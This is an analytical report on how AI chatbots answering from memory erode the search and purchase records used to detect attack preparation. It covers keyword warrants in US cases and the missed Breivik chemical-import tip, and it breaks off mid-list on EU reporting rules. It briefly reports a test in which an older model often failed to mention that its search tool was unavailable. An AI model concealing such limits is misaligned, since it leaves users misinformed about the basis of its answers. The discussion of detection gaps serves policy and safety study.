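# Lost warning signs when AI models supply hazardous knowledge from memory instead of search

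## What a search leaves behind and what an answer from memory does not

A person preparing an attack usually has to find things out first. Since the 1990s, that has mostly meant using search engines, opening web pages, querying databases and ordering supplies, and each step can leave a record with a company or institution. Police, prosecutors and biosecurity specialists (people who work to keep dangerous pathogens and toxins from those who would misuse them) use these records to detect preparations and to reconstruct them afterwards.

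Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can state many facts without looking anything up. When a chatbot answers this way, no search engine receives a query and no website receives a visit. How much this reduces detection depends on what investigators used search and website records for, and on whether the chatbot's own logs can replace them.

### Misuse signals and their three uses

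A misuse signal is a record or observation that raises the probability that a person is preparing serious harm. In the language of probability, a record S is a misuse signal when people who are preparing harm produce it more often than people who are not, and the size of the update follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after seeing S = odds before × P(S | preparing harm) / P(S | not preparing harm)

Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in a million is preparing an attack, and that such people are a thousand times more likely than everyone else to type a certain query. About one in a thousand people who type it would then be an attacker, so nearly everyone the query flags would be innocent, even though it is a strong signal.

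Early warning means that somebody sees a signal in time to intervene. The screening of DNA orders is an example. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that a company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and question the customer before shipping anything.

When the police have a crime but no suspect, they can look for a detail that few people would have had reason to look up, such as a victim's home address in the week before an arson. The odds are better here because the police can ask about a specific phrase in a short period. To do this, they use a keyword warrant, a court order that makes a search company identify everyone who searched for given terms. It works only if the offender searched for those terms and one company holds everybody's queries in a form it can search.

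At trial, the suspect has already been identified, and prosecutors want to prove knowledge or planning. A browser history from a seized laptop can do that even if nobody looked at it before the arrest.

### Two ways for a model to answer

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that fix how it turns input text into output text. Training sets their values. Software feeds the model a passage, has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Over a vast body of text, training makes this sum as small as it can:

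−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for the weights.

Many web pages, books and articles contain "1869" near the words "Suez Canal" and "opened". During training, each such passage pushes the model's weights slightly in the same direction. When a user later asks what year the canal opened, the model processes the question using its weights, which no longer change, gives "1869" a high probability and outputs it. This is an answer from memory. Researchers call the knowledge stored in the weights "parametric knowledge", because weights are also called parameters.

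An answer from memory has no list of sources because the model's weights do not contain one. Training on each page makes small adjustments to the same numbers, and the weights keep no record of which page contributed what. A user can ask for a reference, but the model generates it the same way it generated the answer, so it may be real, wrong or invented. Someone with access to the training text could search it for matching passages. A match would show that the text was available to the model, but not that the answer came from it.

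Even a successful trace would not lead to the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the company gathers public web pages with a crawler called ClaudeBot, whose visits website operators can recognize. A website may well have a log entry for the page behind an answer, but the entry records a visit by Anthropic's crawler from before the user asked.

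When a model looks up an answer, it first writes a search query. Software belonging to the provider (the company that runs the model on its own servers and can log what users type) runs the search and adds the text of the pages it finds to the model's input. The model then generates its answer from the question and the pages. Researchers call this retrieval. Because ordinary software fetches the pages, their web addresses and the times they were fetched exist as data, and the chatbot can show the addresses as links. An investigator can open those links a year later to see which pages the model had in its input, though some sentences of the answer may not have come from them.

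The wording of an answer doesn't reliably show whether the model searched or answered from memory. Only the provider's log of searches does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which models were given a task that would normally need a web search while their search tool was unavailable. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did.

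For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked some of the claims against Wikipedia and selected web pages. In a random sample, 68.4% of the claims were true, and the researchers could neither confirm nor refute another 30.5%. Those unresolved claims may be obscure knowledge or plausible invention. If the models had looked up their answers, the researchers could at least have started from the pages the models used.

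### How good the answers are

A chatbot's accuracy affects how many search records are lost. A user who distrusts its answer will check it elsewhere, which leaves the same kind of record as an ordinary search.

Models have become much better at answering from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, on *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge across economically relevant fields. The test also has an index that weighs correct answers against invented ones. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 4.8 on it, the best result in the original paper, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 44. These figures predate October 2026, when Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, so newer scores are lower and not comparable.

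A model can score high on accuracy and still give many wrong answers when it should have declined to answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from deeplearning.ai, Claude Fable 5 led all models on accuracy in the same test but ranked only 15th on declining to answer instead of answering wrongly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than its predecessor, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

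Search improves models' factual accuracy, but by very different amounts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,104 factual questions without any tools. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which is almost certainly in the models' training data, and the test includes only questions that were hard for a group of open models. A separate part of the benchmark required a search tool. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The two parts use different questions, so the differences only roughly measure what searching adds.

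Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, according to a Hacker News digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Tools may add so little because the exam rewards reasoning as well as stored facts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company's o3 model scored 95.4% with a browser on about four thousand short, plain factual questions, and that o3's earlier, lower scores came from tests without browsing.

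A model's memory is probably good enough to replace many searches for textbook facts. It is less reliable for obscure details, and it doesn't cover events after its training data ends (June 2026 for Fable 5.1).

### How far people have moved from search engines to chatbots

The best independent evidence comes from web browsing records. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) tracked desktop browsing in a panel of US households from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was introducing web search in ChatGPT. Users visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The gap per question may be wider, since one session can include many questions. Some ChatGPT sessions involved no web search, and in others ChatGPT searched but the user never opened the sources.

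Conventional searches also fell among 1,008 households that started using ChatGPT. Compared with households that had not yet started, their weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for the first few weeks and then dropped. By 20 to 30 weeks after adoption, they were down by about 39% of their earlier average. Households choose when to start using a chatbot, perhaps because their needs have changed, so ChatGPT may not have caused the drop. Shi and colleagues therefore also looked at February 5, 2025, when OpenAI opened web search to people without an account. Existing users used ChatGPT more often after that date, but their conventional searches showed no detectable overall change. Only households that had searched little beforehand cut back, by 35.8%.

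Surveys and traffic counts also suggest that people have mostly added chatbots to search engines rather than replaced them. A Pew Research Center survey found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*. Yet 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, according to figures from the web-traffic firm Similarweb cited in Southern (2026), *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*. In November 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at one-fifth of Google's, but Shi and colleagues point out that this count covers only requests that trigger a web search, which leaves out every answer from memory.

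Some specialists doubt that chatbots give attackers much they could not find before. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* argues that much, if not all, of the relevant information is already within reach of anyone with above-average search skills, and that information alone does not make a weapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, thinks the convenience matters. He told Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing one question and hunting for the pieces. Their dispute concerns what an attacker can learn. The sceptical view offers little reassurance about detection, because a chatbot removes the few searches an attacker would otherwise need to find the same facts. The sceptics' point that an attacker still needs materials and practice is more reassuring, since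 buying materials leaves records of its own.

### One question, five routes

The Suez Canal question can travel by at least five routes, and each leaves a different set of records.

| Route | Record of the question | Record of the source | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Query, time, account or network address | Visits to the pages the user opened | Search company, websites, user's device |
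| Chatbot answering from memory | Prompt and answer | None | Provider |
| Chatbot that searches | Prompt, answer and the model's own search queries | Addresses of the pages fetched | Provider; search service and websites in part |
| Agent | Instruction and a log of steps | Pages opened, forms filled in, orders placed | Provider, websites, sellers |
| Model on the user's own computer | Prompt and answer, if the program saves them | None | The user |

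A web search leaves overlapping records with several parties, so if one deletes its copy, another may still have one. A chatbot answering from memory leaves a fuller record of the question, often in whole sentences, but the provider may be the only outside party that has it. When the chatbot searches, websites typically receive a visit from the provider's machine, not the user's. The same is true of an agent, an AI system that searches, browses, buys or runs programs on a user's behalf. OpenAI, for example, runs its ChatGPT agent in a remote browser and uses automated and human review to look for abuse. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own machine, can ask about the canal without an internet connection.

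The AI summaries that search engines now print above their results fall between these routes. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults see them at least sometimes. The search company still receives the query, but a user who stops at the summary visits no website.

A provider may also keep very different records of the same prompt, depending on which of its products the customer uses. Anthropic required users of Claude Fable 5 to let it store their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations under that condition because it did not want to expose its private questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another deeplearning.ai article. Anthropic then dropped the requirement for Claude Opus 5, as *Claude Debuts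 Another Opus* reported.

### Four questions to ask of any record

The value of a record in an actual case depends on four things. The first is who holds it, because a search company, an AI provider, a DNA maker and a suspect with a laptop are subject to different laws and have different reasons to cooperate. The second is whether anyone reads it before the harm occurs. Even a complete log gives no warning if nobody opens it until afterward, though it may help convict someone. The third is whether the record identifies a person, since a prompt from an account under a false name or a query from a library computer can be alarming without revealing who wrote it. The fourth is whether anyone acts on it, because a warning protects nobody if the reviewer who receives it does nothing.

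## Search records: keyword warrants from the Austin bombings to Chatrie

When police seek search records for a crime with no suspect, they nearly always ask Google. In Pennsylvania and Colorado, those records led them to people who had looked up a victim's address before the crime. But investigators read the records only after the crime, and American courts disagree about whether the Constitution protects such records.

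### From a search term to a name

Police usually identify a suspect first, then ask a judge for a warrant to search that person's property. A keyword warrant reverses the order, so lawyers call it a "reverse warrant". The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a report for members of Congress, describes how Google responds to one.

Google employees turn the warrant into a text query, such as "123 Main Street", and run it against billions of daily search records from Google Search and Google Maps. The query usually also matches longer searches that contain the same words, such as "who lives at 123 Main Street, Springfield". Google then removes the account identifiers and gives the police a file showing, for each match, what the person typed, when, roughly where, and which results came back. The police discard entries that don't fit, such as searches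 from the wrong days. Google then names the remaining users under the original warrant or, if that one doesn't cover identities, a second one.

The file can include people with no connection to the crime. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) points out in a template for defense motions that Google will disclose searches for similar addresses in other cities or states. Removing account names doesn't fully hide these people, because a query can contain the searcher's own name or address.

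Google devised this procedure, and Congress has not written it into law. No one outside the company knows how often police use it. Google handles 60,000 to 70,000 search warrants a year, according to Courthouse News' *Colorado district attorney cannot serve Google with overbroad reverse search warrant* (2025), but the company doesn't say how many are keyword warrants.

### Four investigations

In 2016 a man raped a woman on a remote cul-de-sac outside Milton, Pennsylvania. The state police had no clear leads, so they obtained a warrant ordering Google to disclose who had searched for her name or address during the week of the attack. More than a year later, Google disclosed 57 searches, many of them by first responders trying to find the house after the attack (Scolforo, 2026, *Your Google search history can be used against you in court*). But two searches for the address had come from a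 single IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) a few hours before the attack.

That connection led to the home of John Kurtz, a prison guard. Police watched him, collected a cigarette butt he threw away and matched its DNA to DNA recovered from the victim. He confessed to the rape and to attacks on four other women over five years. Police had found the household through the search record, but they needed the DNA to tie Kurtz himself to the crime.

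The Colorado case, *People v. Seymour*, began with a fatal house fire that police believed was arson. They asked Google who had searched for the address over a 15-day period. Scolforo reports that Google returned 61 searches by eight accounts, while the Congressional Research Service mentions five IP addresses, perhaps because it counts only those police pursued. Investigators used a series of warrants to identify three teenage suspects from the anonymous records, including Gavin Seymour, who challenged the search in court.

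Police investigating the 2018 bombings in Austin, Texas, asked much more broadly who had searched for terms such as "pipe bomb" and "low explosives", according to a brief that Scolforo cites from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and the Pennsylvania Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Students, novelists, hobbyists and residents frightened by news of a bomb all look up pipe bombs, whereas few people have a reason to look up a particular house on a remote cul-de-sac.

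The fourth investigation concerned pipe bombs left near the Democratic and Republican party headquarters in Washington on the eve of the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Google complied with several early warrants. In 2023, the Justice Department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two headquarters before the bombs appeared. Google fought this demand, calling it "grossly overbroad" and arguing that it would expose innocent people to government scrutiny over political searches made after a bitterly disputed election. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) reported that the dispute stayed secret until a court unsealed the records in June 2026.

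Companies have little room to resist in this way. In February 2025 a federal court in Washington held that Google could not challenge the constitutionality of a warrant until the government had carried it out. The warrant sought the names of the people behind data Google had already supplied, so the government would have the names before Google could object. A defendant can still object at trial, but the innocent people on the list will probably never get that chance.

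The FBI arrested a suspect, Brian Cole Jr., in December 2025. Investigators identified him using credit purchases, cell tower data and a license plate reader (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The US attorney said at a press conference that they had looked at 233,000 purchases of a single type of part (Michigan Public, 2025). A judge ordered Cole held until trial (Bloomberg Government, *Suspect in DC Pipe Bomb Case Ordered Detained Before Trial*, 2026). The charges are unproven, but purchase and location records, not search records, apparently led investigators to a suspect after nearly five years.

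### Why addresses work better than technical terms

A little arithmetic shows why the Pennsylvania warrant worked so well. Suppose there is one offender, Google's list contains N people, and q is the probability that the offender is among them. Then, before police look at anything else, the average probability that a person on the list is the offender is

q / N

If there is a one-half chance that the offender is on a list of eight people, each person on it has on average a 1 in 16 chance of being the offender. With 300 people, that falls to 1 in 600. If a technical phrase brings in 20,000 people, it falls to 1 in 40,000, and the police have learned very little. A narrow time window helps by shortening the list. In Kurtz's case, it separated two searches made before the attack from dozens made by people responding to it.

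Julia Skinner, a prosecutor in the Kurtz case, similarly told Scolforo that the method works far better with unusual terms, such as a distinctive name or an address, and when the offender planned the crime. She doubted that police use it very often "because what you need to target has to be so specific". Three of the four American investigations relied on names, addresses or places. Brazilian police did the same when they tried to solve the 2018 assassination of the politician Marielle Franco, asking who had searched for her name and the street where she lived.

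The two main complaints about these warrants correspond to N and q. In the Washington case, Google objected to naming hundreds of people, which is a complaint about a large N. Kurtz's lawyer, Douglas Taglieri, challenged q by arguing that police had merely guessed the rapist would have used Google, though he conceded that "it was a good guess".

Language models are much more likely to replace some of these searches than others. A model can explain a technical term from memory, and it can probably give the address of a national party's headquarters. It is much less likely to have a private citizen's address, so a user who wants one still has to look it up, or have a chatbot or agent do so. Technical searches are therefore the most likely to disappear, and they would usually have given police the longest and least useful lists of users. This limits the loss to investigators, except in attacks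 on famous places, whose addresses a model can probably supply too. Police may also still be able to get the prompts themselves with a warrant.

### When investigators read the searches

In all four investigations, police turned to search records after a crime. Keyword warrants practically require this, because a judge needs grounds to believe the records contain evidence of a crime, and police need to know something about the crime to choose a search term.

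Even someone watching every query in real time would have struggled to prevent the Pennsylvania attack, because two searches for a residential address look just like those of a delivery driver or a dinner guest. They became suspicious only once police knew what had happened at that address a few hours later. A technical query such as "pipe bomb" could look worrying before any bomb went off, but nearly everyone who typed it would be innocent.

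When an offender strikes repeatedly, as in a series of bombings, records read after one attack can help police prevent the next. But police need to get the records quickly, and in the Kurtz case Google took more than a year to respond.

We can't tell from these cases how often searches have prompted someone to act before a crime. Litigation over keyword warrants nearly always starts with a crime, so it leaves out cases where a search led someone to prevent one. If an employer or relative notices an alarming search and calls the police, the police already have a name and don't need one from Google. If they then prevent the attack, the search may never come up in court. These four investigations show that keyword warrants have helped police find suspects after a crime, but not that anyone spotted a warning in search records in time.

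### The third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Courts first ask whether the police conducted a search, and then whether it was reasonable, which usually requires a valid warrant. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause, a fair probability that the police will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe precisely what the police may search and seize, a requirement called particularity.

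Police may not be conducting a Fourth Amendment "search" when they obtain search-engine queries, because users give those queries to a company. Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a business can't reasonably expect it to remain private, so police don't conduct a "search" when they get it from that business. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976 and to dialed telephone numbers in 1979. Applied literally, it would leave a great deal of what people do online outside the Fourth Amendment.

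In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception for seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. It reasoned that these records reveal a great deal about a person's life, and that a phone generates them just by being in use, so its owner hasn't really chosen to share them.

In December 2025, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court considered whether the same reasoning protected Kurtz's searches. Three justices thought it didn't, because a cell phone user can't avoid leaving a trail of location data, while someone who types a query and presses "Enter" has chosen to send it to another party. "That user does not have to click on Google," Justice David Wecht said. The justices suggested that people who want privacy can do their research in a library.

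Three other justices upheld the warrant for a different reason, concluding that police had probable cause to look for anyone who had searched for the victim's address before the attack. The seventh justice dissented, writing that probable cause requires more than a "bald hunch". Kurtz lost, but no majority agreed on whether searches are private.

### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned phone location data, but its reasoning may also apply to search queries. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage suggested he had been using a phone, so police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a given place at a given time. Google had the data because its Location History feature recorded a phone's position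 about every two minutes.

The procedure closely resembled the one for keywords. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period. Police narrowed the list to nine and received two hours of location data for each, including movements outside that 150-meter radius. They then picked three, and Google gave them the names, including Okello Chatrie's.

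On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data, even though the data covered only two hours and came from a service he had turned on himself. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, report a 6–3 vote and rank the decision among the most important Fourth Amendment rulings of the century. The next day, the Court vacated two lower-court rulings on geofence warrants and sent the cases back for reconsideration, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).

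The government argued that Chatrie shared his location voluntarily, because Location History is optional. Justice Elena Kagan replied in the majority opinion that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something. She wrote that they don't share private information with a third party "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She also compared Location History to emails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

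That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the opinion of the three Pennsylvania justices, who relied on the user's decision to press "Enter". Looking something up is surely an ordinary use of a phone, and a search history can expose an illness or a political belief at least as clearly as a map of someone's movements. NACDL, the defense lawyers' association, is already advising its members that the ruling has implications "well beyond geofence warrants", and Pacific Legal Foundation asks in *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* whether the ruling's logic extends to Google searches.

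There is a reasonable case for not going that far. The Court's holding covers only cell-phone location data. A phone sends its location in the background, but a person deliberately sends Google a query to get an answer, much as a caller in 1979 gave the telephone company a number to connect. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, wrote that search history falls "squarely within the third-party doctrine" and that the majority had ostensibly left this unchanged. He also warned that the warrant requirement might soon spread to every form of digital surveillance. In a September 2026 update to its report, the Congressional Research Service still listed the ruling's effect on keyword searches as uncertain.

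### Whether any keyword warrant can be valid

Even a ruling that search queries are private would only require police to get a warrant, which they already had in the cases described here. The larger dispute is whether a warrant sought before police have a suspect is ever constitutional. The Supreme Court left that question, as it applied to Chatrie, to the Fourth Circuit appeals court.

In NACDL's *Motion to Suppress Evidence from a Keyword Warrant*, Seymour's lawyers called the method a "modern-day general warrant" because Google has to go through everybody's searches to find the few that match. General warrants, which English authorities once used, named an offense and let officers decide whom to arrest and where to look. The Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent them. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted a similar argument about geofence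 warrants, because Google had to check the location data of 592 million accounts before it could produce a list.

Colorado's Supreme Court disagreed in Seymour's case, holding that the size of the database did not by itself make the warrant too broad, because the search terms filtered out nearly everyone. This reasoning is persuasive for the hundreds of millions of people whose queries a computer checks and rejects without anyone reading them, but less persuasive for those whose searches end up in a police file. There were hundreds of such people in Washington.

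Courts have often admitted the evidence even when they found fault with the warrant. Under the good-faith exception, prosecutors may use evidence from a defective warrant if officers reasonably relied on a judge's approval.

| Case | Did police conduct a search? | Was the warrant valid? | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smith*, Fifth Circuit, 2024 (location) | Yes | No, it was a general warrant | Yes, good faith |
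| *Seymour*, Colorado, 2023 (keywords) | Yes, under the state constitution | Scope reasonable, but the court treated it as lacking individualized probable cause | Yes, good faith |
| *Kurtz*, Pennsylvania, 2025 (keywords) | Three of seven justices said no | Three others found probable cause; one did not | Yes |
| *Chatrie*, US Supreme Court, 2026 (location) | Yes | Left to the Fourth Circuit | The trial court said yes; the Fourth Circuit must reconsider |

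The good-faith exception may help police less as the law becomes clearer, because officers can't reasonably rely on a type of warrant that a higher court has already rejected. For now, the exception allows courts to criticize a search method without freeing the people police caught with it.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence in *Chatrie* suggests a narrower rule. She objected to the later stages, in which police chose, without going back to a judge, whose data to examine more closely and whose name to demand. She noted that they had initially wanted more data and account details for all 19 phones and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Keyword warrants can leave the same choices to the police. If the Fourth Circuit adopts her view, investigators could still search by keyword, but they might have to justify each name to a judge before Google reveals it.

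### Privacy objections and the replies

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Internet Archive and several library organizations told the Pennsylvania court that keyword warrants give police access to the "thoughts, feelings, concerns and secrets of countless people". Besides wrongful arrest, they worry that people who expect the police to read their queries may stop looking up a disease or a political group. In a petition published by the Colorado Judicial Branch, Seymour asked the state's high court to decide whether police may search everyone's Google histories in this way. In Virginia, EFF (2025) and the ACLU argue in a brief that the state constitution forbids keyword warrants altogether.

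Prosecutors reply that keyword warrants are rare and work only with specific terms. Geofence warrants give some reason for caution, since Google received 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 two years later. Colorado's justices wrote that courts could rein in the police later if "dystopian problems emerge". But courts can only rule on the warrants they learn about, and Google's fight over the Washington warrant stayed secret for years.

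Judges sometimes reject keyword warrants. In a different Colorado case in 2025, a judge quashed one because it sought "unusually voluminous" records and placed an undue burden on Google, Courthouse News reported. Utah passed a law restricting keyword warrants. Congress could go further by requiring a second warrant before Google discloses any identity, which would make part of Google's own procedure a legal right.

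In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. If it did the same with search histories and kept no copy, keyword warrants would yield little, even if courts upheld them.

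## Chemical purchases: the warning about Anders Breivik and the duty to report sales

Police in the American investigations turned to search records only after a crime, whereas Norway's security service received a purchase record more than seven months before an attack, but nobody followed it up. On July 22, 2011, Anders Behring Breivik set off a bomb in Oslo's government quarter and then opened fire at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. He killed 77 people. The official inquiry, 22. juli-kommisjonen (2012), traced what happened to the warning.

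### A payment of 121 kroner

Global Shield was an international customs project that tracked 14 explosives precursors, chemicals with ordinary uses that can also be made into explosives. The United States proposed it, and the World Customs Organization ran it with Interpol and the UN's drugs and crime office from November 2010 to April 2011. Norway did not regulate 12 of the 14 chemicals.

The project mainly concerned exports, but an adviser at Norway's customs directorate decided to look at imports too. He had little time, and there was too much commercial trade in fertilizer to check, so he picked out private buyers. In October 2010 he sent the Police Security Service (PST) a list of 13 imports by eight people, who did not include Breivik. An officer there looked up all eight names in PST's register and found nothing.

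In November, the adviser noticed that another private individual, again not Breivik, had imported one of the 14 chemicals from Poland. The seller's website had a Norwegian version, and people were discussing the firm on an online forum for fireworks enthusiasts. The adviser then searched Norway's currency register, which records payments abroad, and found that 41 people in Norway had made 63 payments to the firm that year. Breivik's was the smallest, at 121.22 kroner (about $20). The register did not show what he had bought.

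The adviser emailed the list to PST on December 3, 11 days after Breivik paid. The finance ministry's answers to a parliamentary committee, *Svar på spørsmål fra Stortinget, Den særskilte komite* (Finansdepartementet, 2011), confirm the date, the amount and the number of names. Early news reports gave different figures. SBS's *Police probed Breivik in March* quotes PST's head, Janne Kristiansen, telling Norwegian television that PST received a list of 50 to 60 names in March. She may have taken the month from PST's archive, which logged the December email on March 10, according to *Evalueringsrapport* (2012), PST's review of its own conduct.

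### Nearly five months without a case officer

Within days, a postal employee gave the adviser a second reason for concern by telling him that small parcels of chemicals from Poland seemed to be growing more common, and that some might contain ingredients for explosives. On December 6 he asked Norway's civil protection directorate about the rules. That afternoon it replied that private individuals could legally have the chemicals he had listed, that these could be used to make explosives, and that he should tell the police. He forwarded the exchange to PST 34 minutes later.

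The PST liaison officer who received the emails looked up the one confirmed importer but none of the 41 people on the attached list. He passed the case to the section that works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which replied that it dealt with exports, not imports. Managers then debated whether to spend time on lawful chemicals and who should do it. One officer in the counterterrorism section had wanted the case since February, but he needed approval from his manager, who was waiting for a decision from superiors.

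PST finally assigned him the case on April 28, 2011. He replied that he would be on leave and vacation for the next ten weeks and would start on it over the summer. He had still not gotten to the documents when the bomb went off.

Unlike the search records in Pennsylvania and Colorado, this record included names from the start and reached an agency responsible for preventing terrorism while there was still time to act. It failed because no one at that agency acted on it.

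### PST's defense

Kristiansen's first explanation, days after the attacks, was that PST could not simply put people's names in a register, and that it had checked the names on the list and found nothing on Breivik. But PST's own review found that nobody had checked the 41 names before July 22. The service's spokesman also conceded later that PST could legally keep information for up to four months while it worked out whether it was relevant, according to newsinenglish.no's *Attacks could have been prevented*. In a letter to the justice ministry that October, Kristiansen gave the different reason that private imports of chemicals were not a priority.

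The law may have been a greater obstacle for customs. Read literally, the customs act let officials share such information only if they reasonably suspected that someone had already committed a fairly serious offense. The commission did not decide whether the adviser was allowed to send his list, and a more cautious official might not have sent it.

The review's main defense is that checking the names would not have led PST to Breivik. To test this, PST reconstructed what its officers would have found in December 2010. Police registers then mentioned 20 of the 41 people, and two of the entries concerned explosives, one of them about a 15-year-old who had set off a small charge. Breivik had a fine for graffiti, a conviction for driving a moped while drunk, a dropped financial case and permits for two rifles. Several others on the list looked more worrying. PST also considered visiting everyone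 on the list, but thought Breivik, who then lived with his mother in Oslo, would probably have given officers no reason to return.

The view that Norway could have done more, often traced to customs, is based on a confidential report by US customs authorities. The website newsinenglish.no, citing the newspaper *Bergens Tidende*, wrote that the report suggested better cooperation between Norwegian police and customs could have prevented the attacks. The finance minister told parliament that the report contained no such statement, only that the bombing showed the need for a coordinated effort and that "no country is immune from terrorist acts".

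The Norwegian commission made the stronger case against PST. It called the service's leadership and its handling of the tip blameworthy. It also argued that the review had considered only PST's usual practice, under which irregularities involving weapons or chemicals were not enough to justify a follow-up.

### Combining weak signals

Other records about Breivik existed, but several institutions held them.

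| Record | What it would have shown | Could PST search it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| PST's intelligence register | Nothing | Yes |
| Police registers | Minor offenses, a dropped case and permits for two rifles | Yes |
| Currency register | After December 22, a payment of over 15,000 kroner from his company to another Polish firm | Yes |
| Customs and postal records | A helmet with a visor, a bulletproof vest and a gun part | No |
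| The second Polish firm's sales records | That the larger payment was for one of the 14 chemicals | No |

Each of these records has an innocent explanation, and PST's review largely assessed them one at a time. Together they are more informative. For two signals A and B, Bayes' rule becomes

odds after A and B = odds before × P(A | preparing harm) / P(A | not) × P(B | preparing harm, A) / P(B | not, A)

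The last fraction compares people who have already shown signal A, because two signals often have the same innocent cause. Gun permits are an example. Nearly half a million people in Norway had one, roughly one in ten. If every attacker had a permit, finding one would multiply the odds by about ten for a person picked at random in Norway. But 12 of the other 40 people on the list also had permits, perhaps because interests in fireworks and guns often go together. For people on the list, a permit could therefore multiply the odds by only about three.

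Even so, that check would have cut the list from 41 people to 13. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 of the innocent gun owners had also ordered body armor from abroad. A second check for those orders would then have left Breivik and, on average, fewer than one other person.

This calculation benefits from hindsight, because it assumes that the list contained an attacker and that body armor was the right item to look for. If only one such list in a thousand contained an attacker, a person who matched on all three points would have about a 1 in 600 chance of being one. Those odds would not justify an arrest, but they might justify checking that person's other payments. In Breivik's case, an officer who checked after December 22 would have found a payment more than 100 times larger than the first.

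PST objected that it would have had to investigate the other 40 people just as thoroughly. It said fewer than ten people stood out enough to deserve that, and Breivik was not one of them. By July 22 the same search of the currency register would have returned 76 names, and other firms were also selling similar goods to Norwegians.

After the attacks, PST contacted 139 people who had bought from firms Breivik had dealt with, including 29 from the December list. Twelve of the 139 caused concern, and PST gave two of them special attention because it suspected them of buying chemicals that can be used in explosives. Both were on the December list, and police arrested one of them. The tip therefore deserved a case officer whether or not it would have led to Breivik, though PST had far more staff and information for this work after the attacks than before.

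The 22 July Commission's *Preliminary English Version of Selected Chapters* (2012) concludes that with better methods and a broader focus PST "could have become aware of the perpetrator", but that there are no grounds for saying it could and should have averted the attacks. That seems fair, because finding him would have required officers to pursue the list persistently, get help from customs and the post office, and put a lawful purchase ahead of cases where they already knew of a threat.

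### The duty to report suspicious sales

PST's review describes one way the service might have caught Breivik. He bought fertilizer in May 2011, after moving to a farm. If PST had already asked fertilizer sellers to report customers who seemed odd, one of them might well have reported him, and local officers might have visited the farm and discovered what he was doing. PST considered this chain of events unrealistic. It did not examine whether a seller would have found anything strange about the purchase.

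EU law now requires sellers to make such reports. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars the general public from buying or possessing certain explosives precursors above set concentrations, although member states may license people to have some of them. The reporting duty covers these chemicals and others. It applies to anyone who supplies them, in a shop or online, and to online marketplaces that connect buyers with sellers, but not to companies that run AI models.

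A transaction is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds, after weighing all relevant factors, to suspect that the chemical is meant for making explosives illegally. The regulation tells sellers to look in particular for a customer who:

- seems unclear about what the chemical is for;
- seems unfamiliar with that use or cannot explain it plausibly;
- wants quantities, combinations or concentrations that are unusual for legitimate use;
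- won't provide proof of identity or address, or show that they are buying for a business;
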